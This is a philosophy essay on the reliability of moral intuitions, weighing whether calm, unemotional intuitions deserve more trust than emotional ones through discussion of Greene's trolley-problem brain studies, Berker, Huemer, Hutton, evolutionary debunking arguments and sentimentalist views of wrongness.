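Sinhababu's other method also relies on disagreement. If a process leads people to inconsistent beliefs, we can know that some of those beliefs are false without knowing which. Suppose that 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no moral question by consulting their calm intuitions, and 600 say yes and 400 say no. If the question has a right answer, at most 60% of them are right, so they can't be 80% reliable on this question. If a long series of questions splits people 60 to 40, at most 60% of their answers are true overall, and they reach 60% only if the majority is right every time.

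The method gives only an upper limit on reliability, and the real figure may be far lower, since people who all agree may all be wrong. The limit applies to a group, and one member might still be right about everything. The result also depends on which disagreements we count. People who disagree about whether a medical treatment is morally required may only disagree about whether it is safe, and Sinhababu leaves such cases out. If researchers choose questions because people disagree about them, and rarely ask whether it is wrong to leave a neighbour stranded out of laziness, the process will look less reliable than it is.

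Sinhababu thinks the limit on many moral beliefs may be low, because he counts the beliefs of all cultures throughout history, and people have disagreed about slavery, punishment and even genocide. He supposes that emotional responses produce most of these beliefs, while introspection, which is a reliable guide to what our experiences are like, produces the belief that pleasure is good. If so, we should trust the belief about pleasure and doubt the others, which leads to hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. But a critic could say that introspection reveals only what pleasure feels like, and that we rely on intuition for the further claim that it is good. The belief that pleasure is good would then come from moral intuition, and hedonists would have no special reason to trust it.

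### Does an intuition need independent confirmation?

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks we already know enough about moral beliefs to show that nobody can rely on an intuition alone. Musschenga sets out Sinnott-Armstrong's five principles. A person needs confirmation if she is partial, if people disagree with her and there is no independent reason to prefer her view, if emotion is clouding her judgment, if the circumstances encourage illusions, or if her belief comes from an unreliable or disreputable source. Ben's calm helps him only with the principle about emotion. People often have a stake in moral questions without noticing it, and many moral disagreements persist even when everyone agrees on the facts and the meanings of the words.

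This leads to a dilemma for intuitionists. Ben isn't justified in trusting his intuition unless he has confirmation that it is reliable. But if he has confirmation, Sinnott-Armstrong says, his justification depends on an inference from that confirmation. Either way, his intuition doesn't justify his belief without inference, so it can't stop the regress of reasons.

Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow reply that confirmation can restore a justification without replacing it. Suppose a wall looks red to me, and someone warns me that a red lamp may be shining on it. I check the lamp and find that its light is white. I needed to check, but my belief that the wall is red still rests on how the wall looks. The fact about the lamp only removes my reason for doubt. In the same way, Ben could learn that people disagree much less about broken promises than about most moral questions. This would remove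 a doubt about his intuition, and the intuition could go on justifying his belief.

The reply is convincing about what Ben's belief rests on, but it doesn't excuse him from looking for confirmation. If he has a serious reason to doubt his intuition and nothing to counter it, he still isn't justified. How many people are in this position depends on how strong the evidence of unreliability is. Musschenga requires less than Sinnott-Armstrong does. He thinks people may claim justification without inference if they know what can distort their intuitions and are willing to reconsider them when there is evidence of distortion.

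### Hutton on unreliable emotions

In *Unreliable Emotions and Ethical Knowledge*, Hutton argues that a person can form reliable beliefs from unreliable emotions if she notices when not to trust them. Critics often say that emotions are too unreliable to be a source of moral knowledge, and Hutton agrees that they are unreliable. For example, people who grow up in a homophobic society may feel indignant when they see two men kiss, and a bad mood can make anyone indignant at a harmless remark.

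He first illustrates the point with eyesight. Two people see accurately 99% of the time by day and 50% by night, and have as many visual experiences by night as by day. One always believes what she sees, so 74.5% of her beliefs are true. The other suspends judgment at night, so 99% of her beliefs are true, although she sees no better than the first.

Embarrassment at one's own indignation can be a similar warning. Suppose that a woman has 1,000 moral emotions, of which 800 fit their objects. She feels embarrassed or otherwise uneasy about 200 of them, including 160 of the 200 that don't fit. If she forms beliefs only from the 800 emotions she isn't uneasy about, 760 of those beliefs are true. Her beliefs are then 95% reliable, even though her emotions are still only 80% reliable.

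Hutton stresses that her unease is no more accurate than her emotions, since both are right 80% of the time. But the example works so well mainly because her unease catches 160 of her 200 mistakes. If it were equally accurate but much rarer, catching only 40 mistakes and wrongly flagging 10 fitting emotions, her beliefs would be only about 83% reliable. So it is important to find out empirically how many of our mistaken emotions come with any warning.

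Some of the worst mistakes may come with no emotional warning. A man who has always lived among people who share his prejudice, for example, will probably not be embarrassed by it. Hutton also recommends paying attention to feelings of doubt, to conflicts with one's other beliefs, and to how other people react. He calculates that if two people each have an independent 95% chance of noticing a warning, there is a 99.75% chance that at least one of them will. But people who grew up with the same prejudice tend to overlook the same things, so their chances aren't independent. Hutton accepts that a person whose emotions are badly out of line with the moral truth can't gain knowledge in this way.

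Most of this advice applies equally to calm intuitions. Ben may have no feeling to be embarrassed about, but he can notice that he is unsure, that his verdict conflicts with another of his beliefs, or that a sensible friend disagrees. Hutton's argument therefore implies that Ana could end up with more reliable beliefs than Ben even if his intuitions were true more often than her emotions, provided she was better at noticing when to distrust herself.

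### Harrison's learned competences

Harrison thinks an emotion justifies a belief only if it comes from a competence that the person has learnt. She rejects the view that how the emotion presents things is enough, and the view that its reliability is enough. My fear of a dog justifies my belief that the dog is dangerous if the fear comes from a learnt ability to recognise dangerous dogs. The nervous coffee drinker has no such ability, since without the coffee she wouldn't be nervous on the right days.

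Harrison thinks these competences are quite specific. An expert on dog behaviour might fear dogs only when she should, but fear the wrong things in the rest of her life. It would be odd if those other fears stopped her fear of a snarling dog from justifying anything. Harrison also describes a woman whose colleagues make sexual remarks that everyone else in the office considers good-natured fun. She has learnt from experience that such remarks lead people to take her work less seriously, and the remarks now make her angry. Harrison thinks her anger justifies her belief that the remarks are offensive, even if an upbringing in a sexist society has made many of her other emotions unreliable.

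This seems to conflict with Sinhababu's view that a new topic doesn't make a new process. But both could be true if training is one of the conditions that affect how well a process works. The expert would then be reliable about dogs because of what she has learnt about them.

Harrison discusses only emotions, but a learnt ability doesn't have to involve feeling each time someone uses it. Suppose Ben spent years organising lifts to hospital. At first he was indignant when drivers let patients down, and he gradually learnt to tell a good excuse from a bad one. Now he tells them apart without feeling anything. If this ability justified his beliefs when he was indignant, it is hard to see why it would stop justifying them once he is calm.

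Cleo's case is less clear. Harrison builds on Ronald de Sousa's idea that children learn which emotions fit which situations by starting from their instinctive responses, but Cleo never had instinctive moral responses. She would have to learn another way, for instance by seeing what happens to people when promises to them are broken. In one of her two imagined pasts, she learnt this way, and she could have a competence without ever having been indignant. If she learnt from the tutor, she has no competence, even though she is right about broken promises, because she would have thought them harmless if he hadn't minded them.

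The tutor also trained her patiently for years, so long practice can't make the difference. Harrison says that a social bias isn't a competence because it responds to irrelevant features of people, and she could say the same about the tutor's dislike of whistling. But we need some moral beliefs to decide which features are irrelevant, so we can't use her account to identify competent people without relying on moral intuitions.

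## Are unemotional intuitions more trustworthy than emotional ones?

For a reliabilist, affect matters only if it changes how often a person's intuitions are right. Many philosophers think that it does, and for the worse. Suppose Ana is indignant about the man in bed partly because his neighbour reminds her of her grandmother, and would have shrugged if the neighbour had been a young man. The resemblance makes no moral difference, so to that extent her indignation is a poor guide to how wrong the act was. Ben, who feels nothing, seems safer from this influence. The general argument goes like this:

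1. Emotional intuitions often respond to features of a case that make no moral difference.
2. Unemotional intuitions respond to such features less.
3. So when an emotional intuition conflicts with an unemotional one, the unemotional one should carry more weight.

The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have given the best-known version, which draws on brain experiments. Huemer's version does not depend on brain scans, and it favours a much smaller class of intuitions.

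### Greene's experiments

Greene calls a judgment characteristically consequentialist if it is easy to defend by pointing to good consequences, such as the judgment that one may turn the trolley towards one person to save five. A characteristically deontological judgment forbids an act even though it would do more good, such as the one against pushing the man off the footbridge. According to Greene's dual-process theory, automatic emotional responses drive the deontological judgments, controlled reasoning drives the consequentialist ones, and the two processes compete. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), Greene adds that deontological philosophy is largely a rationalisation of these emotional responses, though he calls his argument speculative.

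Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, describes the imaging studies. In 2001 Greene and his colleagues had nine people read more than fifty short dilemmas inside a scanner that tracks oxygenated blood, a fairly good sign of neural activity. After each dilemma, participants pressed a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Twenty of the dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to steer a harvester towards the larger crop of turnips. Nine more people took part in a second experiment, and in 2004 the researchers added another 32.

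Scanner results are too noisy for a comparison of just two cases, so the researchers sorted all the moral dilemmas into "personal" and "impersonal" ones. A dilemma was personal if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group and the harm didn't come from redirecting an existing threat. Pushing the man is therefore personal, while turning the trolley is impersonal because it redirects an existing threat.

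Activity rose in several brain regions associated with emotion when participants considered personal dilemmas, and in regions associated with abstract reasoning and working memory when they considered impersonal ones. Greene's theory predicted both results. But activity in the posterior cingulate, another region associated with emotion, accompanied *consequentialist* answers to personal dilemmas, which the theory did not predict. Greene suggests that the emotions behind deontological judgments work like an alarm, and those behind consequentialist judgments like a currency. Berker replies that the only evidence for this difference is Greene's introspection.

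The theory also predicted that people who approve of a personal harm should answer slowly, because they first have to override an emotional response. Answers of "appropriate" did take longer, averaging 6.8 seconds, compared with 5.0 for "inappropriate". But the personal dilemmas included cases that almost everyone quickly rejected, such as one in which an architect considers pushing his hateful boss off a building. Without those cases, there was no reliable difference. In *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, Greene (2009) concedes that a reanalysis by Jonathan McGuire and colleagues "convincingly overturned" his team's interpretation of these data, but maintains that the dual-process theory doesn't depend on the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas.

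Brain scans show only which activity accompanies a judgment, so Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, tried to interfere with the reasoning. Participants judged hard dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and responding to every 5. One dilemma asked whether to smother their own baby to stop soldiers from finding and killing a whole group of people in hiding. Adina Roskies and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong explain in Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that the extra task should make consequentialist answers slower and rarer. It slowed those answers but not deontological ones, and participants still gave consequentialist answers just as often. The researchers suggested that people were pushing through the distraction. Roskies and Sinnott-Armstrong object that this makes sense only if people knew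 beforehand which answer they wanted to reach.

In a set of notes on the article, Greene complains that Berker misunderstands his methods and dismisses most of the relevant evidence in footnotes. One study in those footnotes supports Greene. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno found that people who had just watched a comedy sketch were more willing to push the man than people who had watched a dull documentary. The clip made no comparable difference to their willingness to turn the trolley. This suggests that a bad feeling about pushing helps produce the usual verdict, and that amusement weakens that feeling, though the history of the disgust experiments is a reason for caution about any single study of this kind. But the study doesn't make consequentialist answers look more trustworthy, because if the result is real, some people approved of killing a man because they had just watched something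 funny.

There is reasonably good evidence that emotion contributes to the verdict against pushing, but much weaker evidence that people reach consequentialist verdicts without emotion.

### From brain scans to moral theory

Singer and Greene think that these findings discredit deontological intuitions but not consequentialist ones. On their account, people recoil from pushing because humans evolved in small groups, where violence was always close and physical. In a passage that Berker quotes, Singer says it makes no moral difference whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible only two hundred years ago.

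Berker separates this argument from two weaker ones. The first relies on the unsupported assumption that emotion is a worse guide than reasoning. The second is that emotions are unreliable because they are quick rules of thumb. But psychologists usually call a rule of thumb unreliable because they can check it against known answers, which is rarely possible in ethics. A quick rule can also be perfectly accurate. For example, we can find out whether a number is divisible by three by adding its digits and checking whether the sum is divisible by three.

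Singer's argument is better because he identifies a feature that people respond to and claims that it doesn't matter. Berker's first objection is that Singer and Greene have probably identified the wrong feature. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people are sitting on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. Someone can save them by pushing the tray round, but it will then crush a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, although by Greene's test it is as personal as pushing a man off a bridge. Greene admits that his test doesn't work. Until somebody finds the feature that people do respond to, we can't tell whether it is irrelevant. Perhaps people object to using the man on the bridge as a tool for stopping the trolley, and many philosophers think this matters a great deal.

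Berker also points out that Singer and Greene need to show that deontological intuitions are worse than consequentialist ones. A deontologist will say that consequentialist intuitions ignore things that matter, such as the fact that a benefit to one person doesn't make up for a harm to another. If she is right, both kinds of intuition are faulty, and we can't tell from the experiments which is worse.

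His main objection is that the neuroscience adds nothing to Singer's argument. The argument is just as convincing if we delete the word "emotional." It depends on the claim that physical closeness makes no moral difference, which brain scans could not have shown. People believe this claim because it seems true when they think about it. Bedke agrees that anyone who argues this way relies on at least one moral intuition.

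This doesn't protect every emotional intuition. Berker himself says that no reasonable philosopher thinks it matters in itself whether someone kills with bare hands or from a distance. If an experiment showed that a person's verdict depended only on this difference, she would have good reason to give it up, even if she had reached it calmly. Her reliance on an irrelevant feature discredits the verdict, and her feelings are at most a clue to what that feature is.

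An emotional intuition may be wrong because of an earlier mistake that involved no emotion. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) report an argument by sceptics about the role of affect that before anyone can be angry about a killing, she has to work out who did what and whether it was intentional. If she gets this wrong, her anger will be misplaced.

### Unemotional, slow, abstract and consequentialist

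Singer and Greene argue for trusting *consequentialist* judgments. Using their argument to defend *unemotional* intuitions requires assuming that those intuitions are also consequentialist. But an intuition can be consequentialist, unemotional, slow, or abstract without having the other three features, though it is easy to assume that they occur together.

| Intuition | Unemotional? | Slow? | Abstract? | Consequentialist? |
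|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's, that the man in bed acted wrongly | yes | no | no | no |
| That it is wrong to treat people as mere means | usually | perhaps | yes | no |
| That the right act is always the one with the best consequences | usually | perhaps | yes | yes |
| A reader's horror that nobody will pay a little to save a thousand starving children | no | no | no | yes |

Even Greene's brain-scan results don't correspond neatly to consequentialist and deontological answers. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the dilemmas Greene's team used. A majority saw a choice between a consequentialist option and a deontological one in only 15 of the 41 dilemmas.

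The most serious problem for the argument is that a judgment can be unemotional without being slow. If Greene's theory is correct, people reach consequentialist verdicts by controlled reasoning, but a verdict reached by conscious reasoning isn't an intuition. So the theory contrasts emotional intuitions with reasoning, and has no implications for intuitions like Ben's, which involve neither emotion nor conscious reasoning.

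Some evidence suggests that consequentialist verdicts need effort. *Dual processes and moral conflict* (2017) cites a study in which people with more working memory tended to give more of these verdicts, as well as experiments that limited people's time or attention. But the paper's own experiments suggest that people also notice the appeal of the better outcome without effort. Participants were less confident when saving more people conflicted with a rule against harm, and a distracting task didn't remove this effect.

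In a 2019 paper, *The Intuitive Greater Good*, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for an immediate answer, under time pressure and while doing a memory task, and then let them think again. Most people whose final answer was consequentialist had already given that answer the first time.

This result makes it more likely that there are outcome-based *intuitions*, perhaps including the calm view that it is better to save five people than one. But it also removes a reason to trust them, because if people don't reach these verdicts by careful deliberation, its virtues can't count in their favour. The speed of an answer also doesn't show whether feeling influenced it, since someone may choose to save the five out of pity. In *Intuitions, Rationalizations, and Justification*, Hindriks (2014) thinks that affect and cognition can each play a part in both quick and slow thinking, and that it is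 too simple to call quick thinking unreliable and slow thinking superior.

### Huemer's case for formal intuitions

Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, accepts much of what sceptics say about moral intuitions, including that emotion, self-interest, culture and evolution can distort them. He points out that a court won't let a defendant's friends or enemies serve on the jury, because the danger that their feelings would mislead them is great enough to exclude them even if nobody knows that it would happen. He doesn't conclude that all moral intuitions are worthless, because each influence pushes in a predictable direction. For example, self-interest makes us favour claims that benefit us, so we should be suspicious of those claims in particular.

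Huemer thinks an intuition's level of generality also matters. Concrete intuitions, which are about particular cases such as the man in bed, are susceptible to emotion because cases tend to arouse more feeling than principles do. They are also susceptible to cultural influence, because culture supplies many specific rules about things like marriage and manners but no clear view on the most abstract questions.

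Abstract intuitions have a different weakness, because people judge a general claim by the typical cases that come to mind. Huemer gives a non-moral example about causation. It sounds right that if one event caused another, the second wouldn't have happened without the first. But suppose two assassins fire at the same man, and the first bullet kills him a moment before the second would have. The first shot caused his death, although he would have died without it. The general claim no longer seems right as soon as we hear this case.

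An ethical principle may seem harmless because nobody has yet noticed what it implies. Huemer compares the claim that it is acceptable to kill deformed infants, which arouses strong feelings, with the principle that a being has a right to something only if it can desire it, which arouses almost none. Michael Tooley has used this principle to defend infanticide. A reader who accepts the principle calmly and is then horrified by its consequences can't tell from her initial calm whether she has found a counterexample or a prejudice.

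Mid-level intuitions, such as the intuition that one ought to keep one's promises, have both weaknesses. So Huemer's argument does little to support Ben's intuition about the man in bed, which is concrete, or the principle behind it, which is mid-level. Even if Ben's calm protects him from emotional bias, culture could still have shaped the intuition and the principle.

Huemer trusts formal intuitions most, such as the intuition that "better than" is transitive. He thinks that emotion, culture and self-interest are unlikely to explain these intuitions. He also thinks they don't depend on a survey of typical cases, because we seem to see *why* they must be true. When someone proposes a counterexample, we call the case a paradox rather than simply giving up the principle.

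Stuart Rachels's proposed counterexample to transitivity begins with a year of the most intense ecstasy, followed by two years of slightly less intense pleasure, then four years of slightly less intense pleasure still, and so on. Each stage seems better than the one before. But the series ends with an extremely long period of barely noticeable pleasure, and many people don't find that better than the year of ecstasy. If transitivity is true, at least one of these intuitions must be false. Few people feel strongly about any of them, so we can't decide which to reject by trusting the unemotional ones.

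Some formal intuitions may overgeneralise as well. Huemer's list includes the principle that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. Suppose a doctor has two medicines that would each poison her patient if taken alone but would cure him if taken together. It would be wrong to give him the first and wrong to give him the second, but not wrong to give him both. Like the case of the assassins, this looks more like an ordinary counterexample than a paradox.

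Later in the paper, Huemer uses a more careful version, on which doing both A and B is wrong if doing A is wrong and doing B is wrong *given that one does A*. The medicine example doesn't refute this version, because once the doctor has given the first medicine, she ought to give the second. But the need for the extra clause shows that formal intuitions can also rest on too few examples.

Huemer uses the careful version to show how a formal intuition could count against common-sense morality. Suppose one act would take one unit of well-being from Peter and give Paula two, while another would take one from Paula and give Peter two. Someone who thinks it wrong to harm one person for a slightly greater benefit to another may have to call each act wrong, even if the other is also done. But doing both would leave Peter and Paula each one unit better off, which hardly seems wrong. Huemer admits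 that a deontologist has several possible replies, such as that the second act is no longer a wrongful harm once we do the first.

So formal intuitions can show that a set of moral beliefs is inconsistent, but not which belief to drop. They may deserve more trust than any other moral intuitions, but they don't help with the man in bed, because none of them is an intuition that something is good or bad.

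### What feelings can learn

Premise 1 is most plausible if emotions are crude alarms. Peter Railton, following James Woodward and John Allman, argues instead that moral intuitions come from sophisticated learning systems that work partly through affect. If experience has trained Ana's indignation to distinguish good excuses from bad ones, as years of organising lifts might have trained Ben's, it responds to features that do matter, perhaps including some that she would miss if she reasoned the case out. Berker notes that Woodward and Allman also give examples outside ethics in which automatic emotional processes seem to lead to better decisions than deliberation.

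*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* replies that philosophers still can't appeal to their moral intuitions without giving reasons to trust them. The reply seems right, because learning depends on feedback. A poker player with bad hunches loses money, but a person with mistaken moral feelings may never find out, especially if the people around her share them and praise her for them. Railton's claim shows that we shouldn't dismiss an intuition just because emotion helped to produce it, but it doesn't show that the intuition is reliable. Nor does it show that Ben's calm verdicts are reliable, since they may have come from the same learning, with the same poor feedback.

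*Feeling Good* defends emotion more strongly, treating emotions as much like perceptions and arguing that they support moral intuitions instead of distorting them. An emotion could support an intuition if the two arose independently and agreed, much as a second witness can support the first. But if Ana became indignant only *because* the act already seemed wrong to her, as Price would say she did, her indignation adds no evidence.

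Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* contains a famous case of a correct feeling that conflicts with a false belief. Huck, a white boy in the American South before the Civil War, is helping Jim escape from slavery. He has never questioned that Jim belongs to Miss Watson, so he believes he is wronging a woman who has done him no harm, and he sets out to turn Jim in. But when two armed men ask him who is on his raft, he can't do it, and he tells them it is a white man. He concludes that he was too weak to do the right thing, not that slavery is wrong.

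Huck's sympathy for Jim was a better guide than his moral convictions. But the case isn't a clean test of premise 2, because the belief he acted against was neither calm nor clearly an intuition. Other people had taught it to him, and he felt miserable with guilt for going against it. For a cleaner test, we could imagine that Huck has a cousin who feels neither guilt nor sympathy, and who has an unemotional intuition that it's wrong to hide another person's slave. Anyone who always preferred unemotional intuitions would have to side with the cousin.

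Defenders of the argument can fairly say that their claim is about what is usually true, so one case can't refute it. Many slaveholders, after all, no doubt had strong feelings that supported slavery. But the case shows what a calm intuition can miss. Jim had told Huck that he hoped to buy his wife and children out of slavery. Huck sympathised with Jim as a person with hopes like these, which had no place in the rules about property that Huck had learnt.

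### Wording and order

Berker's main objection, that we need a moral intuition to say which features are irrelevant, has little force against experiments that change only the wording or order of the questions. If it is permissible to turn a trolley, it is permissible however someone describes it. So when the description changes people's verdicts, we know that some of those verdicts are wrong, even if we don't know which.

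In 1996 Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill described options in trolley cases either as killing or as saving. On average, participants disagreed slightly with throwing the switch when the text said that this would "result in the death of the one innocent person", but agreed slightly when it said that the five would be saved. The researchers also asked three trolley questions in one order or in reverse, and participants approved of an act more when it came first than when it came last.

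Emotion could explain the effect of wording, since "death" may arouse more feeling than "saved", but it is a less natural explanation of the effect of order. A person who has just condemned one act may be reluctant to approve of a similar one because she wants to be consistent, and she can want that calmly. If premise 2 is correct, both effects should be smaller among people who feel little about the cases. As Bedke describes these studies, none tested this prediction.

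Research on professional philosophers gives indirect evidence that unemotional intuitions are not more trustworthy. Many philosophers have read about trolley cases so often that, like Kauppinen, they probably feel very little when they read them again. But in 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which people read the cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. The order also changed which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, so it can affect abstract intuitions too.

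In 2022, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists for five biases. The ethicists showed some of them, though in some cases they did slightly better than other people. An earlier study had found that philosophers, like other people, judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves, but Horvath and Wiegmann's study and one other failed to replicate this effect. The philosophers' results are only weak evidence against the idea that calm protects people from these effects, because the experiments didn't establish how calm anyone was.

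Bedke gives several reasons not to draw broad conclusions about moral intuitions from Petrinovich and O'Neill's results. They asked people whether they approved of an action, not how it seemed to them. A person may also agree more or less strongly without changing her mind about what is permissible. And most of the cases were difficult, asking what to do all things considered. Few people who think that a broken promise counts against an act would change their minds because of the order of the questions.

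### Evolution

Singer supports premise 1 by arguing that our ancestors evolved quick emotional responses to close-range violence. He also claims that consequentialist intuitions are not an outcome of our evolutionary past, but Berker doubts this. Everything people can do has some evolutionary history, including mathematics, so having one may not be a reason to distrust emotional intuitions in particular.

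So an evolutionary origin does not by itself defeat an intuition's justification. Cullity (2006), in *As You Were?*, discusses Richard Joyce's proposal for telling when it does. On this proposal, the best explanation of why we make a judgment supports the judgment if its truth is part of that explanation, and undermines it if the explanation would be just as good whether or not the judgment was true. Accurate eyesight helped our ancestors avoid predators, so evolution is no reason to distrust our eyes. Huemer thinks values are different, because an animal that values its own survival and its young leaves more offspring whether or not these things are objectively good.

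Huemer lists intuitions that natural selection might have favoured, including that we owe far more to our relatives than to strangers and that human interests matter vastly more than those of other animals. Such claims can seem true to people without stirring any emotion, and many readers will calmly accept that a human life matters more than a cow's. If they have this intuition because of natural selection and not because it is true, the absence of emotion doesn't make it trustworthy.

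Huemer thinks that abstract intuitions are safer, because our distant ancestors probably did little abstract reasoning. This may be true of claims about the structure of value, but it is less convincing for substantive principles. A consequentialist who tells us to produce the best outcome must also say which outcomes are good, and she will probably say that suffering is bad. Natural selection would have led animals to avoid pain whatever the moral truth was. The claim that suffering is bad may still be as secure as any claim in ethics, but its generality doesn't protect it from the argument.

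Sharon Street applies the argument to all our value judgments, on the assumption that moral facts are independent of our attitudes. She thinks that if evolution contaminated the judgments we started with, reflection can't help, because we can only test some contaminated judgments against others. Huemer compares our intuitions to six witnesses who saw a getaway car. If two of them independently report the same number plate and the other four each report a different one, the two are very probably right, although most of the witnesses are wrong. Similarly, a large group of intuitions that fit together might be accurate even if most intuitions are not.

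The comparison works only if the witnesses haven't influenced each other. If evolution gave everyone the same bias, our intuitions would agree whether or not they were true, like witnesses who all copied the number from one newspaper. Calm and emotional intuitions might agree for the same reason. Huemer therefore needs his other point, that we can often predict the direction of a bias and look for intuitions it wouldn't produce. The intuition that we should help distant strangers even if it leaves our families somewhat worse off passes this test fairly well, and people can have it with or without emotion.

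### When a calm intuition conflicts with an emotional one

Even if premises 1 and 2 were both true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Suppose Ana and Cleo each consider the same 1,000 acts, half of which are wrong. Irrelevant features often upset Ana, so 30% of the permissible acts seem wrong to her, but so do 95% of the wrong ones. Irrelevant features rarely influence Cleo, so only 10% of the permissible acts seem wrong to her. But she overlooks much that matters, so only 40% of the wrong acts do. If their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, they will disagree about 465 acts, and Ana will be right about 320 of them, or 69%.

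I made these figures up, and different ones would favour Cleo. The argument also needs the premise that people who feel nothing don't cancel out the benefit of having fewer false alarms by missing more of what matters. None of the experiments above measured this.

The evidence justifies distrusting an emotional intuition when the feeling comes from outside the case, such as from a comedy sketch, or when it depends on a feature that hardly anyone thinks relevant on reflection. It doesn't justify trusting intuitions less just because they are emotional. It also doesn't justify giving extra trust in general to calm intuitions about what is right or good, because culture, evolution and the order of the questions may all influence people who feel nothing. Formal intuitions have a better claim to extra trust, but that is because of what they are about and how we seem to grasp them. A consequentialist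 verdict is no more trustworthy because of which part of the brain was active when someone reached it.

If Ana and Ben disagree about a case, they will learn more by changing its details one at a time than by asking which of them is calmer. If Ana's indignation disappears when the neighbour no longer resembles her grandmother, she should discount it. If it disappears only when the neighbour has another way to get to hospital, she was responding to something that matters, and Ben should check whether he had noticed it.

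## Does someone who feels nothing lack evidence about value?

A sentimentalist may say that Ben lacks something no further fact about the neighbour could supply. A man who can't tell red from green by looking may still know that the postbox on his road is red, because someone told him or because he knows that British postboxes usually are. His belief is justified, but he can't see that the box is red, and if nobody had ever seen red, nobody could have told him. On this objection, Ben and Cleo are in the same position with wrongness. They can infer that an act is wrong, or take someone's word for it, but it never appears wrong to them.

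According to the objection, people who feel nothing can still have justified moral beliefs, but their own intuitions cannot justify those beliefs. An intuition without emotion could therefore never stop the regress of reasons.

### Danger, jokes and broken promises

Kauppinen's argument for the comparison depends on a distinction between two kinds of property. Danger is a risk of harm, which exists whether or not anyone is afraid. Fear can make a climber aware that her rope is dangerous, but she can also notice this calmly. Being funny is response-dependent, meaning that it consists in, or is fixed by, the response it calls for, which is amusement. A man with no sense of humour can believe that *The Simpsons* is funny because everybody says so, but nothing in it will seem funny to him. Kauppinen treats wrongness like being funny:

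1. Wrongness is response-dependent, because an act is wrong just when it merits disapproval.
2. A response-dependent property can appear directly only to someone who is having the response.
3. So an act can appear wrong only to someone who disapproves of it.

"Disapproval" has to mean a feeling here, even if only a calm passion. If a cold verdict were enough, Ben would already be disapproving.

Kauppinen also suggests a more exact version of the first premise. Perhaps an act is wrong if and only if anyone who successfully took up the "common point of view" would endorse disapproving of it, unless there is a sufficient excuse. Someone who takes up this point of view has the facts right and sets aside her own interests and moods. Kauppinen defends a similar account elsewhere, but in this argument he only supposes it is true.

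### Is wrongness like red?

Szigeti (2021), in *Emotions as indeterminate justifiers*, explains how people's responses could determine whether something has a property such as being green. We start from how things look to people, then discount the responses of colour-blind viewers and of anyone looking in strange conditions. What counts as green depends on the pattern in the remaining responses. Individual viewers can be wrong, but it is impossible for everyone to be wrong all the time.

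If normal people's feelings determined what is wrong, as normal vision determines colour, surveys could settle moral disputes. Szigeti's *No Need to Get Emotional?* (2013) discusses an experiment by Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro, who found that people who favoured utilitarian answers to cases like the trolley problem tended to be more callous and to have more psychopathic traits. On the colour model, these people would be the equivalent of the colour-blind, so we could ignore their verdicts, and the experiment would be evidence against utilitarianism. Szigeti thinks this would be a mistake even if utilitarianism is false. He seems right, since a moral theory doesn't become less plausible because callous people favour it.

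Kauppinen's version avoids this result because it makes wrongness depend on what merits disapproval, and a whole town may be indignant about something that doesn't merit it. But this makes wrongness less like red. A postbox that looks red to normal viewers in daylight is red, but Ana's indignation doesn't settle whether the man in bed merits it. Kauppinen accepts that her intuition is likely to mislead her unless she comes close to the common point of view.

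Even if all and only wrong acts merit disapproval, it does not follow that wrongness *depends* on disapproval. Price could agree that wrong acts merit disapproval and say that they merit it because they are wrong. Similarly, true claims merit belief, but hardly anyone concludes that their truth depends on people believing them.

Even if wrongness depends on our responses, those responses needn't be emotions. At the end of the 2021 paper, Szigeti suggests a theory on which values depend on various human responses, possibly including desires, preferences and intuitions. On such a theory, Ben's calm intuition could be one of the responses that wrongness depends on.

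### Can Ben see that an act merits disapproval?

Even if the first premise is true, the second doesn't follow, because someone can detect a property that depends on a response without having that response. In an example Szigeti takes from David Shoemaker, two professional comedians go through jokes for a show and judge which are funny without laughing or feeling amused. An atheist anthropologist could likewise become a good judge of what a community holds sacred without ever feeling awe. Szigeti also mentions people who are too tired or depressed to feel joy or anger but can still recognise that the emotion would be fitting.

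Kauppinen could reply that the comedians are predicting a laugh, or relying on jokes that amused them in the past. This is probably true, since they will decide that a joke isn't funny after all if one audience after another sits in silence. But Ben's verdict doesn't seem to depend on an audience. He would have to withdraw his verdict if he learnt that the neighbour had cancelled, but not if everyone in town shrugged at the story.

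Wrongness is also more like danger than like funniness in that we can explain moral verdicts in a way that we can't usually explain jokes. If someone doesn't find a joke funny, an explanation rarely helps. But suppose someone points out that the neighbour turned down two other lifts because the man had given his word. That fact is part of why the man merits disapproval, and Ben can appreciate it calmly.

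A sentimentalist may fairly ask how Ben knows that this fact merits disapproval when the colour of the neighbour's coat doesn't. Ana's indignation doesn't answer that question either. If she wonders whether her indignation is merited, she has to consider the same facts as Ben. Kauppinen says that moral indignation includes an expectation that everyone should share it, which may explain why it *feels* merited. But a racist's indignation can include the same expectation.

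Sentimentalists have another reason to think Ben is missing something. In *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness*, Cowan explains that sentimentalists are looking for "evaluative data", which would support beliefs about value much as sensory experience supports beliefs about the physical world. In his example, James tells colleagues intimate details about his partner and is then overcome with guilt. The guilt can justify his belief that he did wrong only if he is justified in believing that he shared the details. But Cowan thinks the guilt also contributes something new. James may already believe that his partner matters to him and that trust is important in a relationship, but neither belief directly supports the conclusion that he did wrong.

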